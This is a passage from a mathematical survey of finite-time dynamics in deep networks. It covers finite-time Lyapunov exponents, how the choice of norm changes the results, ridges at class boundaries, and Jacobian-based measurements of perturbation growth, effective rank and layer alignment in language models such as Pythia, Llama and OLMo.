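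Berger, Doan and Siegmund (2008), in *Nonautonomous Finite-Time Dynamics*, note that this notion misses temporary behavior because $C$ can be very large. Over a finite interval, a large enough $C$ can hide any behavior. For example, the alternating stack of $A$ and $A^\top$ satisfies the inequality for all disturbances over 12 layers when $C$ is 1.4 billion and $\alpha = 1$.

Setting $C = 1$ closes this loophole. Karrasch's version, the exponential monotonicity dichotomy, requires that between any two chosen times, every disturbance in the first subspace shrinks and every disturbance in the second grows. He calls a linear system with this property hyperbolic, and calls it attractive if the first subspace contains all disturbances. For a nonlinear stack, the condition applies to the Jacobians along one trajectory.

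The results depend heavily on the choice of times. If we choose only the first and last layers, the growth rates are the finite-time exponents, and the stack is hyperbolic if none of them is zero. If we include every layer, attraction requires each layer's Jacobian to have all its singular values below 1. In the first section's three-layer network, the derivatives were ½, ½ and 2. If we compare only the start and end, this network is attractive, with an exponent of $-0.23$. If we include the intermediate layers, it is neither attractive nor repulsive, because the first two layers each halve small perturbations and the last layer doubles them.

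Karrasch collects the growth rates in a spectrum, which in $n$ dimensions consists of at most $n$ closed intervals. In the three-layer example, the spectrum is the single number $-0.23$ when only the two end points are used, and the interval from $-0.69$ to $0.69$ when all layers are used. Adding intermediate times can only enlarge the spectrum. The spectrum's distance from zero also measures robustness, because the dichotomy persists under any change to the system that alters the growth rates by less than this distance.

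His framework requires invertible maps. A residual layer is invertible if its correction scales distances by a factor less than 1, but training does not enforce this.

Finite depth also leaves the two subspaces partly undetermined. Suppose every layer multiplies the first coordinate by $\mu > 1$ and divides the second by $\mu$. With infinitely many layers, only vectors along the second axis keep shrinking, but with $K$ layers, any vector $(a, 1)$ with $|a| < \mu^{-(2K-1)}$ shrinks at every layer.

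| Rate $\mu$ | Tilt allowed from the second axis, 12 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | less than 0.00001° | practically 0° |
| 1.01 | 38° | 8° |

With fast layers, 12 steps determine the shrinking direction almost exactly. With layers that change lengths by 1%, a wide cone of directions qualifies.

Berger and colleagues also classify individual states by how disturbances change at a given moment. All disturbances shrink in attracting regions and grow in repelling regions. In hyperbolic regions, a disturbance that has started to grow keeps growing as long as the trajectory stays in such regions. In elliptic regions, some disturbances switch from growing to shrinking and others from shrinking to growing. This partition extends earlier work by Haller on fluid flows. It suits ocean currents and other flows known only for a limited time. Classical hyperbolic trajectories are unavailable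 for these flows because they are "infinite-time objects", as *Finite-time Lagrangian transport analysis* (2009) puts it.

### How the units change the answer

All of these finite-time notions depend on how one measures length. Suppose we measure the second coordinate in units ten times smaller, so that its numerical values become ten times larger. The matrix $A$ then turns into

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

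and its largest singular value falls from 2.12 to 0.61. The same layer amplified some disturbances in the old units and shrinks all of them in the new ones. Rasmussen notes that finite-time attraction depends on the metric in this way, while his notions for an infinite past or future do not.

The exponent depends less on the choice of norm as depth increases. If the ratio of one norm to another always lies between 1 and $c$, their values of $\sigma_1(M)$ differ by at most a factor of $c$, and the exponents differ by at most $(\log c)/K$. For $c = 10$, this bound is 0.19 for 12 layers and 0.023 for 100. An exponent of 0.1 measured over 12 layers could therefore have the opposite sign under another norm.

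Some growth remains whatever units are chosen. The new units that make $A$ contract also raise the largest singular value of $A^\top$ to about 20. No choice of units makes both layers contract, because a change of units leaves the eigenvalues of their product unchanged. One of those eigenvalues is 4.49, so the product lengthens some vector at least 4.49 times in any norm, provided the same norm is used at the start and the end. Berger and colleagues remark that if the norm may change with time, it is easy to make a given state attracting or repelling. A norm that varies from layer to layer therefore needs a justification independent of the result.

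### Which norm suits a network?

In a residual network without normalization, the units of the state are arbitrary, because one can rescale a coordinate, adjust all the weights that read from it or write to it, and get the same outputs. Normalization removes most of this freedom because it divides each token's vector by a quantity based on its Euclidean length, which would change if a single coordinate were rescaled. This is some reason to use the Euclidean norm in a transformer.

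In the pre-norm design, the layers take only the normalized vector as input, so it also makes sense to divide a disturbance by the current length of the token's vector. If a disturbance doubles while the vector triples, later layers receive a smaller relative change. Dividing this way changes the unit of measurement at each layer, but the normalization justifies it.

The Euclidean norm still counts changes that never affect the prediction. To exclude them, we can measure the change in the output probabilities. Let $p$ be the vector of probabilities and $\delta z$ a small change in the logits, the scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is then approximately

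$$\frac{1}{2}\, \delta z^\top \big(\operatorname{diag}(p) - p p^\top\big)\, \delta z.$$

The matrix in the middle gives the Fisher metric in terms of the logits. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so it has length zero in this metric. With two possible outputs, the same change in the logits is about five times shorter when the network gives one output a probability of 99% than when it gives each 50%.

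The Fisher metric suits the output, but we need a different norm for the input, such as the Euclidean length of the change in the token vectors. If we used the Fisher metric at every layer, measuring a disturbance by its eventual effect on the output, the disturbance would have the same length at every layer by definition. Every disturbance that affects the output would then have an exponent of zero. Multiplying the input norm by a constant shifts all exponents equally, so it does not affect comparisons between prompts.

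*Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) gives a reason to measure hidden states as well. A disturbance may grow in the hidden state without affecting the output, because the readout (the final linear map to the logits) is insensitive to the direction in which it grows. But a small change in the readout could let the disturbance affect the output. Growth in the output probabilities is therefore the right measure for the robustness of current predictions, and growth in the hidden state matters if someone might retrain or replace the readout.

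### Ridges between classes

In fluid dynamics, maps of finite-time exponents help find Lagrangian coherent structures, which are surfaces that organize the motion of a fluid over a limited time. Kuehn and Wöhrer, following Haller, define a repelling structure as a surface that pushes nearby particles apart more strongly than neighboring surfaces do. The direction of greatest stretching is perpendicular to the surface. Such a surface usually appears on the map as a ridge, where the exponent is higher than on either side, although ridges and coherent structures do not always coincide.

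The stack that adds $(x - x^3)/2$ has a ridge at 0, where its two groups of inputs meet. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, looked for ridges in trained classifiers. They used tanh multilayer perceptrons, which have different weights in each layer but no skip connections. The first task was to separate points inside a circle from points outside it, using 40,000 examples. All networks reached at least 98% accuracy.

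In narrow, deep networks, a ridge of large exponents followed the boundary between the classes, and the direction of greatest stretching was perpendicular to it. The ridge became sharper as depth increased, but $\sigma_1(M)$ on it leveled off because, according to Storm and colleagues, the network only needs to turn the distance between neighboring examples on opposite sides of the boundary into an output difference of about 1. The second singular value kept falling exponentially with depth.

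The ridges gradually disappeared as the networks became wider. A wide network can separate the classes by embedding the inputs in a high-dimensional space, even if its hidden weights are random and only the readout is trained. Storm and colleagues found that the error of such networks fell as width increased, although training all the weights gave lower errors. A boundary between classes can therefore exist without a ridge. This matters for transformers, which are usually hundreds or thousands of dimensions wide.

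Storm and colleagues trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, reaching 98.88% accuracy. In a two-dimensional projection, the digits formed ten clusters, with small or negative exponents at their centers and larger ones around them. Test images with larger exponents had higher error rates, and an ensemble of ten networks gave less certain predictions for them. When small changes gradually turned a 9 into a 4, the exponent rose near the boundary between the two digits and then fell.

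### When a boundary has no ridge

Panahi and colleagues proved that the link between ridges and boundaries depends on where one measures growth and how one trains the network. In their simplest case, two classes are equally frequent and have the same spherical Gaussian spread. Let $r$ be the signed distance from the boundary and $\alpha$ the distance between the class means divided by the variance. The optimal predicted probability for one class is then $1/(1 + e^{-\alpha r})$. The table gives the growth factor $\sigma_1$ for an ideally trained network with $\alpha = 2$.

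| Where one measures growth | On the boundary | Distance 1 | Distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Logit, trained with cross-entropy | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Raw output, trained with squared error | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

All three have the same boundary, but the cross-entropy logit is $\alpha r$, which grows at the same rate everywhere, so it has no ridge. With three symmetrically placed classes, even the probabilities can have a valley. At a point on the boundary where the two leading classes each have probability $a$, growth has a local minimum across the boundary if $a < 0.379$ and a local maximum if $a$ is larger. Small trained networks closely matched both calculations.

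Growth in hidden states is even less predictable, and a ridge in a hidden layer does not prove that there is a boundary nearby. Panahi and colleagues construct a network with a two-dimensional hidden state and a readout that ignores the second coordinate. Growth that affects the readout is greatest on the boundary, but total hidden growth is 1.01 there and 2.04 at a point well inside one class. Storm and colleagues measured exponents in the last hidden layer, so the ridges they found are evidence only about the networks they tested.

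Training can produce such a ridge. Panahi and colleagues fine-tuned a small classifier on two interlocking half-moons, penalizing hidden growth that does not affect the readout and visible growth that fails to decrease away from the boundary. With the penalty, 0.12% of 4,813 test points had more hidden growth than the nearest boundary point, compared with 19.2% after ordinary further training, and accuracy was nearly the same.

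### Training against large exponents

Kuehn and Wöhrer, conversely, aimed to flatten the ridge, because large exponents mean high sensitivity to small changes in the input. They trained neural differential equations with two-dimensional states on 4,000 half-moon points, from time 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. One model used the same weights throughout. The other used five sets of weights, each for two units of time, which made it non-autonomous.

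Both models had a ridge close to the decision boundary. In the first model, the second exponent on the ridge was positive, so nearby states separated in every direction. In the second model, it was negative, so nearby states separated in one direction and converged in the other. This is hyperbolic behavior in Karrasch's sense if one compares only the start and end.

To the usual training loss, Kuehn and Wöhrer added $\gamma$ times the average over the data of

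$$\max\big\{\lambda([0, T_1], x),\ \delta\big\},$$

where $\lambda([0, T_1], x)$ is the exponent up to time $T_1$. Exponents below the threshold $\delta = 0.05$ incur no extra penalty. When the penalty covered the whole interval, exponents fell but the predictions hardly changed, because the trainable output layer compensated for the weaker separation.

The penalty had more effect when it covered only the early layers, where the curved boundary straightened most. The first model used $\gamma = 2$ and $T_1 = 2$, and the second used $\gamma = 20$ and $T_1 = 6$. The ridge weakened near the center of the data, and the band of uncertain predictions around the boundary widened. The first model kept its accuracy. Ending the penalty at an early layer also saves computation, since the work needed to compute its gradient is estimated to grow with the square of $T_1$.

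Kuehn and Wöhrer conclude that the penalty improves robustness against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input designed to alter its predicted class. They support this with plots but don't report success rates for attacks. A wider band makes confident mistakes near the boundary less likely, but an attack still succeeds whenever it moves an input across the boundary, even if the transition is gradual.

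The size of the change needed to cross depends on more than the exponent. For a two-class network with logit $\ell(x)$, Panahi and colleagues estimate it as

$$\frac{|\ell(x)|}{\|D\ell(x)\|},$$

where $D\ell$ is the derivative of the logit with respect to the input. If training halves both the logit and its derivative, the exponent up to the logit falls, but an attacker needs the same change as before.

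## Perturbation growth measured in trained language models

The trained networks in the previous section were small classifiers. Several recent studies have computed Jacobians in language models, and their results seem to conflict. Layers look aligned in one study and unrelated in another. Much depends on which Jacobian each study computed, since the studies differ in whether they include the skip connection and the other tokens, and whether they average over prompts.

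### Growth in single layers and in the whole stack

Pythia is a family of language models with public checkpoints, which are weights saved at different stages of training. Farid analyzed 11 checkpoints of Pythia-70M, which has 6 layers, and 6 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, which has 12. He used eight prompts, each cut or repeated to a length of 16 tokens, and estimated the largest singular values of the Jacobians with ten steps of the power method. These Jacobians act on the vectors of all 16 tokens together, so they include the effect of one token on another.

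For each layer, he reports how much the most sensitive direction grows relative to the state itself:

$$\log \sigma_1(J_l) - \log \frac{\|x_{l+1}\|}{\|x_l\|}.$$

For the whole stack, he reports the finite-time Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ and the ratio

$$\kappa = \frac{\log \sigma_1(J_{L-1} \cdots J_0)}{\sum_l \log \sigma_1(J_l)}.$$

The ratio is 1 if the most stretched directions line up from layer to layer.

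| Quantity | 70M, untrained | 70M, trained | 160M, untrained | 160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean relative growth per layer | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Whole-stack exponent $\lambda$ | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Ratio $\kappa$ | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

Before training, a typical layer of Pythia-160M stretched its most sensitive direction 1.8 times as much as it stretched the state. After training, the ratio was almost nine. Little of this growth accumulates across layers. After training, $\kappa = 0.22$, so the 12 layers together produce as much logarithmic growth as 2.6 perfectly aligned average layers, down from 6.2 before training.

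The growth per layer was still rising at the last checkpoint, step 143,000, whereas the exponent of Pythia-70M hardly changed after step 4,000. The rise was uneven at first, and by step 128 the relative growth in the last layer of Pythia-70M had fallen from 0.53 to 0.22.

In Pythia-160M, the small rise in the exponent during training, from 0.45 to 0.58, increases the greatest growth over 12 layers from a factor of about 220 to about 1,050. Farid corrected only the per-layer figures for the growth of the state, but we can use his averages to correct the exponent too. The mean of $\log \sigma_1(J_l)$ is $\lambda/\kappa$, and subtracting the relative growth from it gives the growth of the state, about 0.28 per layer before training and 0.47 after. Subtracting this from the exponent leaves about 0.17 per layer before training and 0.11 after, a difference small enough to come from rounding. In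 Pythia-70M, the corrected exponent stays near 0.3. The correction therefore strengthens Farid's conclusion that single layers become much more sensitive during training while the whole stack does not.

Farid measured two small models, with short contexts and few prompts, and leaves open whether larger models behave the same way. Ten steps of the power method may also have been too few where the largest singular values were close together, in which case his figures are too low.

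### How many directions survive the stack

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed complete Jacobians for three larger models. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B each have 32 layers and token vectors of length 4,096, and Gemma 4 E4B has 42 layers and vectors of length 2,560. For each of 1,000 text samples from WikiText-2, they recorded the last token's vector at every layer and differentiated that layer at the vector.

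They passed the token through each layer without the tokens before it. A lone token attends only to itself, but in context it also attends to other tokens, and a small change in its vector shifts the attention weights. The Jacobians are therefore exact for the isolated token but only approximate its response within the text. They also omit all effects of one token on another, which Farid's Jacobians include.

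To count the directions that a matrix passes on with appreciable strength, Fernando and Guitchounts use the effective rank

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

If $r$ singular values are equal and the others are zero, the effective rank is $r$. In Llama, the effective rank is about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the product of all 32 layers. For the full product, it is 5.9 in Gemma and about 42 in OLMo. The effective rank falls most steeply when the product is extended back to the earliest layers.

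OLMo's developers also released its initial random weights, so the effect of training can be separated from that of the architecture. The untrained network has an effective rank of about 4,006 for the last layer and 326 for the full product. Fernando and Guitchounts describe the trained product, whose effective rank is 42, as two orders of magnitude below initialization. That fits a comparison with the untrained last layer, but the untrained product's effective rank is only about eight times that of the trained product. This factor is probably too low, because they kept only the 512 largest singular values when multiplying the matrices, which capped the effective rank of any product at 512. The true value for the untrained product could be much higher.

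Some loss of rank comes from multiplication alone. A similar count of directions is the participation ratio, $(\sum \sigma_i^2)^2 / \sum \sigma_i^4$. For a product of $L$ independent, very wide Gaussian matrices without skip connections, this ratio is the width divided by $L + 1$. At width 4,096, it falls from 2,048 for one matrix to about 124 for a product of 32. Some directions grow more than others by chance, even though the matrices have no common directions, so a low-rank product is not evidence that the layers are aligned.

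### What happens when non-normality is removed

Fernando and Guitchounts also measured how close each layer is to a symmetric matrix. They computed the overlap between the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most and the 64 output directions that the layer maps those inputs to. This overlap, called self-alignment, is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for random directions. In Llama, it rises from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29, which they describe as a change from rotation to near-symmetry.

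Much of this change comes from the skip connection. Without it, the self-alignment stays below about 0.20 at every depth. The norm of the correction's Jacobian falls from 96% to 52% of the norm of the layer's full Jacobian, so the identity matrix contributes more in later layers. The correction's Jacobian never becomes close to symmetric.

About 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs. Fernando and Guitchounts take this as a sign that trained transformers process information through rotations, but the high percentage alone is not evidence of learned structure. A random real matrix of width 4,096 has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so about 99% of its eigenvalues are complex.

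Their main experiment tests whether non-normality causes the low rank. It uses the Schur decomposition, which writes a square matrix as

$$J = Q(\Lambda + N)Q^*,$$

where $Q$ preserves lengths, $\Lambda$ is diagonal and contains the eigenvalues, and $N$ has nonzero entries only above the diagonal. The matrix is normal exactly if $N$ is zero. In the matrix $A$ from the previous section, $N$ consists of the entry 2. With this entry, $A$ has singular values of 2.12 and 0.12 and an effective rank of 1.02. Without it, both singular values are 0.5 and the effective rank is 2.

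Fernando and Guitchounts averaged each layer's Jacobian over the samples, multiplied its $N$ by a number $c$, and recomputed the product of all the layers' Jacobians. Scaling $N$ changes the non-normality of the individual layers but not their eigenvalues.

| Model | $N$ removed ($c = 0$) | Trained ($c = 1$) | $N$ doubled ($c = 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
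| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

(The trained values for Llama and OLMo differ somewhat from the 6.7 and 42 above.) In untrained OLMo, changing $c$ had almost no effect.

The low effective rank depends on the pattern of $N$ rather than its size. When Fernando and Guitchounts replaced $N$ with random matrices of the same overall size, the effective rank rose to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo. When they kept $N$ but chose $Q$ at random for each layer, the effective rank was 16.5 in Llama, still fairly low, but 305 in OLMo. The pattern of $N$ therefore produces much of the low rank in Llama by itself, while in OLMo the directions $N$ acts on also matter.

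In Llama and Gemma, most of the reduction in effective rank remains after removing $N$, so their conclusion that removing it largely dissolves the bottleneck is too strong for these models. Without $N$, Llama's effective rank is 45, still only about 1% of its 4,096 dimensions, and the learned non-normality accounts for only the last factor of six. The experiment also requires choosing an order for the eigenvalues, because the Schur decomposition is not unique. A different order changes both $Q$ and $N$, and can therefore change the matrix that remains after removing $N$.

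### What an averaged Jacobian measures

Averaging Jacobians over prompts is a further difficulty, because the average can behave differently from the Jacobian for any single prompt. Suppose one prompt gives a Jacobian with diagonal entries (10, 0.1) and another gives (0.1, 10). Each amplifies perturbations in one direction and shrinks them in the other, but their average is 5.05 times the identity, which amplifies all directions equally. Averaging can also cancel perturbations that each Jacobian preserves. The identity matrix and its negative both preserve the size of every perturbation, but their average is zero.

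Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, extend the first example to any number of dimensions. They take matrices whose singular values decay exponentially and randomly assign those values to directions. The average of many such matrices has nearly equal singular values, although no individual matrix does. They then computed 768 Jacobians for each of four language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, using 96 prompts. Each Jacobian measured how a change at the middle layer affects the next token's vector at the last layer. In two-dimensional projections of the singular values, the averaged Jacobian differed visibly from the individual ones.

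Their main subject is the Jacobian lens, a tool that Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026 to translate a vector from an intermediate layer into words. The lens multiplies the vector by an averaged Jacobian and then applies the model's final normalization and readout. Let $h_{l,t}$ be the vector at layer $l$ and token position $t$. The averaged Jacobian is

$$J_H(l) = \mathbb{E}_c\, \frac{1}{H} \sum_{\tau=1}^{H} K_{c,\tau}, \qquad K_{c,\tau} = \frac{\partial h_{L,\,t+\tau}}{\partial h_{l,t}},$$

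where the context $c$ specifies the prompt and the position $t$. The average therefore runs over prompts, positions and the $H$ tokens that follow.

For a vector $v$ of length 1, Ostrow and colleagues split the response into three factors:

$$\|J_H v\| = a(v)\, \rho_\tau(v)\, \rho_c(v).$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average length of $K_{c,\tau}v$. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is the fraction of this length that remains after averaging over the following tokens within each context. The context coherence $\rho_c$ is the fraction that then remains after averaging over contexts.

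For example, suppose a perturbation changes one output coordinate by 4 and 2 at the next two tokens in one context, and by $-3$ and 1 in another. The average size of these four changes is 2.5. The averages within each context are 3 and $-1$, and their average size is 2, so $\rho_\tau = 2/2.5 = 0.8$. The average over both contexts is 1, so $\rho_c = 1/2 = 0.5$. The product $2.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.5$ equals this overall average.

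The factorization is true by definition, because each denominator cancels the numerator before it. It is useful because it shows which directions the lens favors. A perturbation can grow strongly and still be nearly invisible to the lens if its effects point in different directions in different contexts. Dividing $\log a$ by the number of layers gives a quantity that resembles a finite-time exponent but also depends on how long an effect persists across tokens.

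Ostrow and colleagues call a direction with high context coherence roughly autonomous, meaning its effect is the same in every context. This sense differs from the one in the first section, because the maps can still change from layer to layer.

The theory was tested on artificial sequences driven by three hidden variables, each moving on a ring of 2 or 8 positions. At each step, a variable either continues around its ring at a fixed speed, with some random deviation, or jumps to a random position. The tokens reveal the positions only at some steps, so predicting the next token requires memory.

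The lens can be calculated exactly for the optimal predictor. Let $r$ be the expected share of an observation's influence that remains after one token. The lens weights a stationary variable in proportion to $1/(1-r)$, and a variable that moves to the opposite side of the ring at each step in proportion to $1/(1+r)$. With $r = 0.8$, the stationary variable gets nine times the weight, although both persist equally long.

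Ostrow and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers on the same task. When they varied the persistence of the variables, the lens ranked them as predicted in every run. When they varied the speed, the ranking was correct in every run at one layer and in all but one run at the other. To test the third factor, context coherence, they added a signal that reversed the meaning of some observations. The lens still ranked the variables correctly, but measured coherence varied less than predicted, and several lens directions represented other features of the task. The tests support the theory's rankings in a simple task but do not show how much each factor contributes in a large language model.

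The work does not invalidate the experiment on non-normality. However, that experiment averaged each layer's Jacobian separately over prompts, and neither those averages nor their product needs to resemble the Jacobians for any single prompt. Measuring how many directions survive in a typical forward pass would require multiplying the layer Jacobians for each prompt, computing the effective rank of each product, and then averaging those ranks.

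### Are the layers aligned?

In *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) found that the Jacobians of different layers had similar leading singular vectors in more than 30 trained language models. Untrained models showed no such coupling. In Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B, the coupling increased throughout training and became strongest between neighboring layers.

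Fernando and Guitchounts, by contrast, found neighboring layers aligned at about the level of chance. The two groups measured different things.

| | Block coupling | Forward alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors compared | Inputs with inputs, outputs with outputs | Outputs of one layer with inputs of the next |
| Skip connection | Excluded | Included, with a second analysis without it |
| Other tokens | Present | Absent |
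| Leading directions used | 10, or a tenth of the width | 64 |
| Result after training | Strong coupling | Near chance in most layers |

Here, a layer's input directions are the ones it stretches most, and its output directions are the ones it maps them to. Coupling means that two layers have the same input and output directions. Forward alignment means that one layer's output directions match the next layer's input directions, which makes growth multiply.

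A layer can have coupling without forward alignment. Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1, and let every layer's correction have the Jacobian $2uv^\top$, which turns $v$ into $2u$. The layers are perfectly coupled, but each writes to $u$ and responds only to $v$. Including the skip connection, the product of 12 layers is

$$(I + 2uv^\top)^{12} = I + 24\,uv^\top.$$

Growth adds up instead of multiplying, so the greatest growth over the stack is a factor of 24. If the corrections were $2uu^\top$, the factor would be $3^{12}$, or about 530,000. In the perpendicular case, each layer alone stretches some vector by a factor of 2.41, so Farid's ratio $\kappa$ is 0.30, similar to the values he found in the trained Pythia models. Coupled layers, near-chance forward alignment and a low $\kappa$ can therefore occur together.

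This explanation works for the corrections, which Aubry and colleagues measured, but not for the full Jacobians of Llama's late layers. If neighboring layers had the same leading inputs, forward alignment would equal self-alignment. In Llama's late layers, self-alignment averages 0.56, but forward alignment is near 0.016 except at the very end. The leading inputs of the full Jacobians must therefore change considerably from one late layer to the next, at least for isolated tokens. Computing coupling and forward alignment for the same Jacobians, with the other tokens present, would show how much the treatment of context matters.

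The corrections are somewhat aligned in trained OLMo, where their forward alignment averages 3.8 times the chance level and reaches 0.09 to 0.15 in layers 6 to 14. In untrained OLMo, it is exactly at chance, so training produced some coordination between layers. Llama shows hardly any coordination, with forward alignment at 1.2 times chance.

The numerical coupling score needs some care. For layers $l$ and $l'$, Aubry and colleagues compute

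$$c_K = 1 - \frac{\|U_{l'}^\top J_l V_{l'} - S_l\|_F}{\text{sum of the entries of } S_l},$$

where $J_l$ is the Jacobian of the correction in layer $l$, and $S_l$ is a diagonal matrix of its $K$ largest singular values. The columns of $U_{l'}$ and $V_{l'}$ are the $K$ leading outputs and inputs of layer $l'$, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the root of the sum of squared entries. If the layers share their singular vectors, the numerator is zero and the score is 1.

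However, unrelated layers also score above zero. The term $U_{l'}^\top J_l V_{l'}$ nearly vanishes for them, and if the $K$ singular values are equal, the score is about $1 - 1/\sqrt{K}$, which is 0.68 for $K = 10$ and 0.95 for $K = 400$. Unequal singular values lower the score. The score therefore depends on $K$ and the distribution of singular values as well as on alignment.

Aubry and colleagues found that average coupling correlated with benchmark scores across models ($R^2 = 0.8$). They set $K$ to a tenth of each model's width, so wider models could have higher coupling even without alignment. Width is unlikely to explain all of the correlation, because coupling was more closely related to performance than width, depth or the number of parameters. The matrices $U_{l'}^\top J_l V_{l'}$ had a visible diagonal only in trained models, and this difference does not depend on how coupling is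 normalized.

The correlation does not show that coupling improves performance. Models from the same family share data and training methods, so they are not independent observations. In small image transformers, Aubry and colleagues found a higher $R^2$ of 0.93 across training checkpoints, but coupling and accuracy both rise during training, so they can correlate without a direct link.

### What a low-rank response implies

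A stack can have a low effective rank without attracting. By the finite-time definition in the previous section, attraction requires all singular values of the stack's Jacobian to be below 1, but the effective rank depends only on their relative sizes. A map in 4,096 dimensions that stretches one direction by a factor of 1,000 and leaves the others unchanged has an effective rank of 1.06, although it shrinks nothing. A map that halves every direction attracts and has an effective rank of 4,096.

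In both Pythia models, the whole-stack exponent is positive before and after training, so on average these stacks are not attracting by that definition. If all but a few singular values were well below 1, a low rank would mean that nearby states approach a low-dimensional surface, like the attractive manifolds in the section on pullback attractors. Establishing this requires comparing the singular values themselves with the growth of the state.

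A low effective rank is also a poor guide to how much information a model keeps. As with contraction in the section on pullback attractors, the amount depends on the numerical precision and the readout, and the effective rank measures neither.

A Jacobian also describes only small changes around one state. The stack from the earlier section that sends positive numbers toward 1 and negative numbers toward $-1$ has almost no response to small changes near either end point, yet its output preserves the sign of the input. The directions of response can also differ between states. For example, the map

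$$t \mapsto (\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t,\ \dots)$$

has a Jacobian of rank 1 at every $t$, but its outputs span every dimension of the space. The average of its Jacobians over a full circle is zero, so the averaged Jacobian would suggest that the output ignores $t$.

Fernando and Guitchounts's measurements support the claim that small changes to an isolated token's initial vector strongly affect the final vector along only a few directions. They interpret this low effective rank more broadly, as an upper limit on the number of independent features that one forward pass can carry from the initial vectors to the output. But effective rank is not a strict limit, because weaker directions can also carry information.

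Seven directions could encode a token's identity even if that limit were strict. The initial vector comes from a finite list, with about 128,000 entries in Llama 3.1, and seven numbers with six distinguishable values each allow 279,936 combinations. Also, most of the information a language model needs about a prompt comes from other tokens through attention, which the Jacobians of isolated tokens omit.

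A direction along which a model's vectors barely vary can still have a large effect on the output, and much of the variation can lie in directions that hardly affect it. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction favored by the Jacobian lens can account for almost all or almost none of the variation in the vectors. They note that Gurnee and colleagues found at most 10% of the variation in the space that the lens identifies.

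## Whether stretches of depth behave like one repeated map

Neighboring layers have different weights but might compute nearly the same map. If so, the state could settle near that map's attractor before the map changed much, and "attractor" would again have roughly its ordinary meaning for that stretch of layers. This depends on how quickly states settle compared with how quickly the maps change with depth.

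### Following a moving target

Suppose layer $l$ moves the state a fraction $\kappa$ of the way to a target $c_l$, and the target moves by $v$ from each layer to the next:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \kappa\,(c_l - x_l), \qquad c_{l+1} = c_l + v.$$

The target $c_l$ is the fixed point of layer $l$. The gap $e_l = c_l - x_l$ obeys $e_{l+1} = (1-\kappa)e_l + v$, so it tends to $v/\kappa$. Any difference from this value shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every $1/\kappa$ layers. With $\kappa = 0.1$, settling takes about 10 layers, which is most of a 12-layer model but a small part of a 100-layer one.

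The table shows how far a state that starts exactly on its target is from that target at the output, as a fraction of the distance the target has moved.

| $\kappa$ | Layers needed to settle, about $1/\kappa$ | Gap after 12 layers | Gap after 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 17% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 60% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 95% | 63% |

A stretch of layers therefore acts like one attracting map if it is much longer than $1/\kappa$ and if $v/\kappa$ is small compared with the differences that matter, such as the distance between the targets for two prompts. The same bound holds for nonlinear layers if each layer shrinks distances by a factor of $1-\kappa$ and its fixed point lies within $v$ of the next layer's. The gap then exceeds $v/\kappa$ by at most an amount that shrinks to zero with depth.

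Pötzsche's example from the first section meets only one of the conditions. Its states settle quickly, since $\kappa = 1/2$, but the fixed point jumps by 4 at every step, and the bounded orbit stays 2.67 away from the current one.

### Moving the state and watching it return

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, looked for attraction in Llama 3.1 8B by perturbing its state and tracking how it changed afterward. For 1,000 samples of WikiText-2, they recorded the last token's vector before attention and before the MLP in each of the 32 layers, for a total of 64 sublayers. They reduced these vectors to two coordinates using principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation.

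They then laid a grid over this plane, typically with 10 points per side. For a single prompt, they replaced the state at a chosen layer with the full-length vector for each grid point and followed it through 12 sublayers, or six layers.

Fernando and Guitchounts give two different accounts of the results. In the preprint, states moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 recovered fairly well, while those moved at layer 0 or 31 often ended far from the original path. In a conference abstract from the same year, they report that states were pulled back toward the original states at layers 0 and 7, but flowed toward other places at later layers. Layer 7 is the only layer where both accounts show a return. In the abstract, they call the result preliminary.

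The replacement also changes much more than two coordinates. A vector rebuilt from a grid point has average values in all the other directions, so it loses nearly everything specific to the prompt. If the earlier tokens kept their own vectors, attention could restore some of this information, and part of the return would come from the driver. A comparison with an untrained model would help show how much of the return is due to training.

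Perturb-and-return experiments can measure contraction, but even a clean return doesn't show whether neighboring layers have similar fixed points. In the moving-target example, the distance between two states that pass through the same layers is multiplied by $1-\kappa$ at each layer, however far the target jumps.

### Can a coordinate trace a periodic orbit?

Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted the value of each of the 4,096 coordinates against its gradient (its rate of change across sublayers) and counted how many full turns the path's direction made. The average was 10.74, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. They described the paths as unstable periodic orbits.

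This type of plot produces rotations by construction. A coordinate with a positive gradient is in the upper half of the plot and moves right because its value is rising, while one with a negative gradient is in the lower half and moves left. Any coordinate that repeatedly rises and falls therefore turns clockwise.

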